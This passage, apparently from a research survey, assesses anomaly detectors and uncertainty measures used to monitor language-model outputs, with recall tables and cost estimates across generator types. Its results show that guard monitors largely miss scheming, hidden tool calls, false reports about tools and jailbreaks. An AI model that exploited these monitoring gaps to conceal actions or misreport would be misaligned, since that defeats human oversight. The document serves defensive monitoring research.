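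For each monitor, they set the threshold so that it flags 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measure recall on each set of failures. To add an anomaly detector, they use a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

They choose the largest weight $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the unfamiliar failures have no influence on it.

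The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's last-layer hidden state at the final token, with safe training conversations as the reference set. The perplexity detector is a separate language model trained on the same kind of conversations. Both need only the generator's text, so an operator who runs the guard model can use them without any other access to the generator.

### What Mahalanobis distance adds

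The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. The final row leaves out the familiar unsafe conversations, which Feng and colleagues include in their averages.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
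| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall from 39% to about 45%. Mahalanobis distance alone provided 6.0 of the 6.9 percentage points gained, so perplexity contributed little on average. Across six guard models of different sizes, adding only Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 2.6 to 7.6 points. Feng and colleagues give no results for Mahalanobis distance without a guard model, so its usefulness as a separate alarm is unknown.

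The gain also depends on what share of safe conversations the monitor is allowed to flag. In a separate set of results for Gemma 2 9B, Mahalanobis distance added 1.2 points when the limit was 0.5% and 12.2 points when it was 2%. At the 1% limit, these results give 43.1% instead of 44.8%, so differences of a point or two between combinations probably mean little.

Feng and colleagues also report that adding the detectors improved recall more than increasing the guard model's size 20-fold did. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 29.3% recall alone and 36.7% with both detectors, while one with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0% alone. With only Mahalanobis distance, the small model reached 34.1%, slightly less than the large one. The larger model also did better for Gemma, where the 27-billion-parameter model reached 40.4% without detectors and the 2-billion-parameter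 model reached 34.8% with both.

On three of the test sets, the best recall that any method achieved with any of the six models was 5.3% for false reports about tools, 14.7% for hidden tool calls and 3.7% for insecure code. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the Gemma guard model raised recall on insecure code to 1.8%, barely more than the 1% of safe conversations that the monitor flags.

A likely reason is that the guard model's hidden states mostly contain the information it needed to separate safe from unsafe conversations in training. When Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation for the largest Qwen model, the familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Distinctions that didn't matter in training can disappear from these states, and a density method can't recover them.

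Perplexity missed the tool failures because averaging over a long conversation again diluted the effect of a few odd tokens. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis detector reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

More varied training data may help more than a density score. Feng and colleagues trained additional Gemma 2 9B guard models, each on six of the seven failures, and tested each model on the one left out. Average recall across the seven failures was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model with Mahalanobis distance. Some of this gain came from test sets that resemble each other, such as the two involving tools. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%, so more varied training data doesn't eliminate the problem of unforeseen failures.

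### False alarms on harmless Swahili

The benchmark also contains 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies only to traffic that resembles the reference set. Suppose a service handles 10,000 safe conversations, of which 100 are in Swahili and the rest resemble the reference set. The monitor raises about 99 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar conversations and 98 on the Swahili ones. About half of the false alarms therefore affect Swahili speakers, who account for 1% of the traffic.

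Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. A few examples can have this large an effect when the reference data vary little in some direction. Suppose 40,000 reference conversations have a variance of 0.01 in one direction, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about 0.06, so their squared distance divided by the variance falls from 10,000 to about 1,700.

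The same change makes the monitor more tolerant of anything else that deviates in that direction. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them. An operator also has to discover each harmless anomaly before adding it, so people must review the alarms, at least at first.

### Which state to read in a continuous generator

The simplest way to monitor a continuous generator is to keep Feng and colleagues' set-up, in which a separate token-based model reads the finished text. The reference set should include good outputs from that generator. Otherwise, the monitor may flag most of the generator's text because it is unfamiliar, as it did with Swahili. The operator should leave out blank, repetitive and cut-off outputs, because the monitor would otherwise learn to accept them.

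Reading the generator's own hidden states could reveal a problem before the text is finished, but the results depend on which state the operator uses. In MOOD, the guard model's final-token state gave an average recall of 44.8%. Averaging over tokens, taking the maximum, or using the original model before guard training gave 39.3% to 40.6%, hardly better than the guard model alone.

In CALM, every draw of the next chunk starts from the same hidden state, so the state's distance can indicate an unfamiliar context but not an odd draw. To score the chosen chunk, a monitor could read the hidden state one step later, once the chunk is part of the input.

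For a latent reasoning model such as Coconut, the obvious hidden states to score are the reasoning vectors. The last one incorporates the most reasoning, but an earlier one might show where the reasoning first became unusual. A diffusion generator has a hidden state for every position at every denoising step. Averaging over the non-padding positions gives one vector per step.

### Separate statistics for each step

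Each latent step needs its own mean and covariance, because pooling the states would recreate the problem that Darrin and colleagues describe. In working Coconut models with several latent steps, the reasoning vectors lie far apart, so vectors from different steps may form different clusters. An operator could fit one mean and covariance to the first vectors from all the reference cases, another to the second vectors, and so on. This is easiest when the number of latent steps is fixed.

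In a diffusion model, the amount of noise also changes between steps. Suppose a clean value has a variance of 0.25, and noise adds 1 at an early step but only 0.01 at a late one. A deviation of 1 then has a squared distance of 0.8 at the early step and 3.8 at the late one. Averaging the two variances would give 1.3 at both steps, making the late deviation look far more ordinary than it is. An operator who changes the number of steps should match the statistics by noise level instead of step number.

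Many separate tests also produce more false alarms. If each of 128 steps had a 1% false-positive rate and the steps were independent, 72% of good outputs would trigger at least one alarm. Neighbouring steps are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the operator should still set the threshold on the combined score. The operator could, for example, convert each distance to a percentile of its own reference data, take the highest percentile in each output, and flag the 1% of outputs where that value is highest.

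### Refitting after a model update

An update can make the reference statistics useless even if the model's answers stay the same. In the first example, suppose an update rotates the hidden space by 90 degrees and adjusts the later layers to compensate. The model would behave exactly as before, but a state that used to be at (2, 0) would now be at (0, 2). With the old statistics, its squared distance would rise from 1 to 16.

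After each model update, the operator has to run the reference cases through the new model and recompute the means, covariances and threshold. The old hidden states can't be converted, so the operator has to keep the original inputs and approved answers. If the new model writes different answers, someone may have to check them before they enter the reference set.

A separate guard model avoids part of this work, because updating the generator doesn't change the guard's hidden states for a given text. The operator still has to check the false-positive rate on new outputs, since an update that changes the generator's style or adds a language could cause the monitor to flag ordinary text as anomalous.

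## Transfer and cost compared across generators

Each monitor needs something different from the generator, so few monitors work on every type of generator. In the table below, "tested" means at least one of the studies discussed so far ran the monitor, or a close variant, on that type of generator. "Untested" means none of them did, though a test may exist elsewhere.

| Monitor | Token model, text only | CALM | Latent reasoning | Masked diffusion | Embedding-space diffusion |
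|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own perplexity | Unavailable: withheld | Unavailable: no chunk probabilities | Possible for the answer, untested | Tested: near chance | Possible, untested: LangFlow gives only a bound |
| Entropy over denoising steps | Unavailable: no such steps | Unavailable: no such steps | Unavailable: no such steps | Tested: the best results there | Possible, untested: LangFlow has token distributions |
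| Agreement among whole answers | Tested: good on short answers | Possible, untested | Tested with added noise and exact matching | Tested: modest results | Possible, untested: new seeds give new texts |
| Redrawing one step and counting matches | Possible, untested: if the interface can continue a text | Possible, untested: needs the hidden state | Unavailable: the step has no randomness | Possible, untested: probabilities are easier to use | Possible, untested: needs a stochastic solver |
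| Verifier model | Tested: misses shared errors | Possible, untested | Possible, untested | Tested: a judge with evidence | Possible, untested |
| Reference-model perplexity | Tested: finds odd prompts | Possible, untested | Possible, untested: short answers score high | Tested only for ranking models | Tested only for ranking models |
| Distance to valid embeddings | Unavailable: no vectors | Possible, untested: decode and re-encode | Possible, untested: vectors normally lie far away | Unavailable: it writes tokens directly | Possible, untested: measure before rounding |
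| Density of hidden states | Tested with a separate guard model | Possible, untested | Possible, untested: separate statistics per step | Possible, untested: separate statistics per noise level | Possible, untested: separate statistics per noise level |

Monitors that need only finished text can run on all five generator types. The CALM column has no tested entries, and the only tests in the embedding-space column ranked whole models.

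### Where the variation comes from

Agreement among repeated answers is the most widely available signal, but it measures different things on different generators.

| Generator | Source of variation | Control over temperature | How to compare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model, text only | Token sampling, part of the model | Some providers fix it | By meaning |
| CALM | Noise in the generative head, part of the model | Below 1 only, by matching repeated draws | Chunks exactly, whole answers by meaning |
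| Latent reasoning | Dropout or noise that the monitor adds | A noise level instead of a temperature | Exactly for numbers and option letters |
| Masked diffusion | Token sampling and random masking, if switched on | Yes, through the token distributions | By meaning |
| Embedding-space diffusion | Starting noise and sometimes solver noise, part of the model | Depends on the design | By meaning |

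You et al. add randomness in two ways, using dropout to capture uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge and Gaussian noise to simulate uncertainty from ambiguity in the input. It is hard to accept the Gaussian noise as a way to measure ambiguity, because the noise level is the same for a clear question and an ambiguous one.

Exact matching counts different wordings of one answer as disagreement, so an alarm threshold set with exact matching isn't valid for comparisons by meaning.

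### What repeated answers cost

A monitor that uses ten samples needs ten generations, or eleven if the system draws the samples at temperature 1 and generates the delivered answer separately at a low temperature, as many experiments do.

The monitor then has to compare the $N$ answers. Testing every pair in both directions takes $N(N-1)$ entailment tests. Greedy clustering, the method used for semantic entropy, needs only $2(N-1)$ tests if all the answers agree.

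| Answers | Tests if all agree | Tests if all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 18 | 90 |
| 20 | 38 | 380 |

A monitor that compares each of $m$ samples only with the delivered answer needs $2m$ tests, or 20 for ten samples. One of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores works this way. For applications that need a fast reply, they advise against scores based on entailment or BERTScore and recommend simpler text comparisons or a language-model judge, which needs no extra samples.

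Total computation and waiting time can differ greatly, because separate samples can run in parallel but the steps within one sample can't. The next table gives the number of generating steps for some typical settings. The counts include the delivered answer as one of the samples and exclude prompt processing.

| Setting | Total steps | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Token model: ten answers of 100 tokens | 1,000 | 100 |
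| CALM: ten answers of 25 four-token chunks | 250 | 25 |
| Coconut: ten paths of 6 vectors and a 4-token answer | 100 | 10 |
| NoisyCoconut: five paths of 8 vectors and a 100-token answer | 540 | 108 |
| Diffusion: ten seeds with 128 denoising steps | 1,280 | 128 |

With enough hardware, ten samples can be generated in parallel, taking about as long as the slowest one. A user who sees only the generated text still pays for all ten.

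Each step takes more compute in a basic diffusion model, which reprocesses every position, than in a token model that stores its earlier results and processes only one new position. With 128 positions, the diffusion model processes about 164,000 positions across the ten seeds, compared with 1,000 for the token model. Detectors that use entropies from a single denoising run don't need the other nine.

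For latent reasoning, the number of steps depends mainly on how much the model writes afterwards. In the NoisyCoconut example, the vectors account for only 40 of the 540 steps. But some of the models that You and colleagues tested use up to 64 vectors, so ten paths with a four-token answer would take up to 680 steps. An operator could run Coconut's reasoning once and resample only the answer, which takes 46 steps instead of 100, but this can't reveal unstable reasoning.

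Jerge and Evans report that the computation their method requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of paths. They generate each path independently. They suggest that paths could share their early computation, or that the system could stop early when the first few agree.

### What a redraw costs in CALM

CALM's generative head has about a tenth of the model's parameters. Counting only the head, redrawing one chunk eight times therefore takes about 80% of the compute of one generating step.

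However, each redraw also has to pass through the decoder, which computes a logit for about 128,000 tokens at each of four positions. Based on the layer sizes and operation counts that Shao and colleagues published, this calculation alone makes up about 45% of the computation in a CALM-M step. Eight redraws would then require about as much computation as 4 steps in CALM-M, or 1.8 steps in CALM-XL, which has 1.82 billion parameters.

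In CALM-M, redrawing every chunk of an answer eight times would take as much compute as generating four extra answers. A meaning-based check with ten samples requires nine extra answers. If only three of 25 chunks contain a name or a date, redrawing just those would take about half the compute of generating one answer.

The monitor needs no extra draws if the system already lowers CALM's temperature with the batch method, because each batch consists of ordinary temperature-1 draws. It only has to count the matches. But by the same estimate, drawing a batch of 100 candidates per chunk raises the computation per step about 50-fold in CALM-M and 23-fold in CALM-XL. The draws can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows much less than the computation.

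### What single-pass monitors cost

A verifier, guard model or reference model reads the finished text once, and the compute this takes doesn't depend on what kind of generator wrote the text. A judge also has to write its verdict, which takes longer if it reasons first.

Density scores need no extra generation, but the operator must store the reference statistics. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the inverse covariance matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing one distance takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible when the monitor scores only one hidden state per answer.

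The token-level method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, which uses every token and every layer, needs more memory and computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the matrices take 2.1 gigabytes, and the distances add about 7% to the computation per token. Relative Mahalanobis distance doubles both figures. For a diffusion model with hidden states of the same size, separate statistics for 128 noise levels would take 8.6 gigabytes for one layer. Compressing the hidden states first reduces the memory and computation needed in all of these cases.

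### How few samples are enough

Pawar and colleagues varied the number of sampled answers from 3 to 20. Ten gave the highest mean AUROC over six text datasets, although the best number differed between datasets. Several of their methods use token probabilities, so this result only roughly supports using ten samples with text-only access.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy works with fewer samples. The table averages the paper's AUROC results over Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B. The text-only columns use the counting version of semantic entropy, and the other two columns use a new estimator that needs the probability of each sampled answer.

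| Dataset | Text only, 2 samples | Text only, 5 samples | With probabilities, 2 samples | With probabilities, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.646 | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.764 |
| SQuAD | 0.627 | 0.727 | 0.689 | 0.738 |
| SVAMP | 0.767 | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.874 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.749 |

Going from two samples to five raised the text-only average by 0.09, but the average with probabilities by only 0.03. With two samples, the counting version has only two possible scores, 0 if the answers agree and 0.69 if they don't. A probability adds information even to a single sample. If the model gave its answer a probability of 0.9, the meaning of that answer must have a probability of at least 0.9, so the semantic entropy is probably low.

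The new Bayesian estimator starts with a prior over how the model's probability is spread across possible meanings and updates it after each sample. An adaptive version keeps sampling until the uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so difficult questions get more samples. This version matched the AUROC of the original semantic entropy with 59% as many samples.

The estimator also has a basic form that uses only counts. If $K$ meanings are possible and meaning $j$ appears $c_j$ times in $N$ answers, the expected entropy is:

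$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(K\alpha+N+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows much like a logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the starting belief. With three possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, two agreeing answers give 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47, while the counting version gives 0 in both cases. This difference matters in adaptive sampling, where the monitor has to compare questions with different numbers of samples.

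A text-only user, or an operator of CALM, could use this basic form. However, Ciosek and colleagues say including the answer probabilities is key to their good results, so the 41% saving may not hold without them.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many meanings the model could produce, including ones the sample missed, and corrects the entropy accordingly, without using token probabilities. It uses the larger of two estimates: the Good–Turing estimate and one based on the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. The second can detect small differences within a cluster. If it gives 1.2 meanings for ten answers in one cluster, the corrected entropy is 0.15 nats instead of 0.

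To test the correction, they compared estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and their probabilities. The correction reduced the mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.45, which means the typical error fell from 0.82 to 0.67 nats. An error of 0.67 nats is still large compared with the 0.90 nats of the bridge example.

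A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect more false answers. When Pawar and colleagues tried a version of the correction on GPT-5.4, the AUROC stayed the same on four of seven datasets and changed by at most 0.025 on the others. Their version counts eigenvalues below a cut-off, which may discard the small differences that McCabe and colleagues wanted to keep. McCabe and colleagues got better results using the estimated number of meanings itself as the risk score. Two such estimates ranked above all but one of the other text-only methods in their comparison.

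### Stopping early

A monitor can save samples by drawing three answers first and continuing to ten only if they differ in meaning. Suppose a model always gives the same meaning on 80% of questions and splits 70 to 30 between two meanings on the rest. The monitor would draw 3.9 answers per question on average instead of ten. But three answers would agree by chance on 37% of the split questions, compared with 3% for ten answers, so the monitor would miss many more uncertain cases.

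Stopping rules can also increase the wait, because the system has to check the first answers before it requests more. Greedy clustering needs fewer entailment tests than comparing every pair, but it can also take longer because later tests depend on the results of earlier ones. The 90 tests needed to compare every pair among ten answers could all run at once.

A rule for choosing an answer can stop after one sample, whereas a text-only consistency monitor needs at least two answers to compare. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) describes a stopping rule that looks for the model's most frequent answer, using information about how its answers are usually distributed. In one setting, with a 95% target for finding that answer, the rule stopped after a single sample and reduced sampling by more than 80% compared with an earlier adaptive rule.

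*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) saves computation by stopping generation partway through an answer. It scores each token from the size of its logits and stops when the highest-scoring tokens no longer change. A text-only user can't see those logits, and the logits of CALM's decoder don't measure the model's uncertainty.

### Matching models for a fair comparison

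To measure how well a monitor transfers, researchers would have to run it on a token model and a continuous generator of equal quality. Two models from Shao and colleagues would be a reasonable starting point because their BrierLM scores are close. The continuous model, CALM-XL, scored 8.53, and their largest Transformer scored 8.98. CALM-XL needs 37% less computation per token, so it could produce about 16 answers with the computation the Transformer uses for ten. Shao and colleagues didn't run a hallucination monitor on either model.

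Existing results don't show whether semantic entropy works better or worse on diffusion models than on token models. Detection varies widely even among token models. In the TriviaQA tests by Ciosek and colleagues, the counting version of semantic entropy with five samples had an AUROC of 0.688 on Mistral, 0.734 on Llama 2 and 0.775 on Llama 3.2. Chang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.689 for semantic entropy on the masked diffusion model LLaDA, which is within this range, but the two studies sampled and labelled answers differently.

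A fair comparison would use the same questions, number of samples, clustering method and labels for both models. It should also match the models by the share of questions they answer correctly, not just by BrierLM, because two models can predict Wikipedia text equally well and still make different numbers of factual errors.
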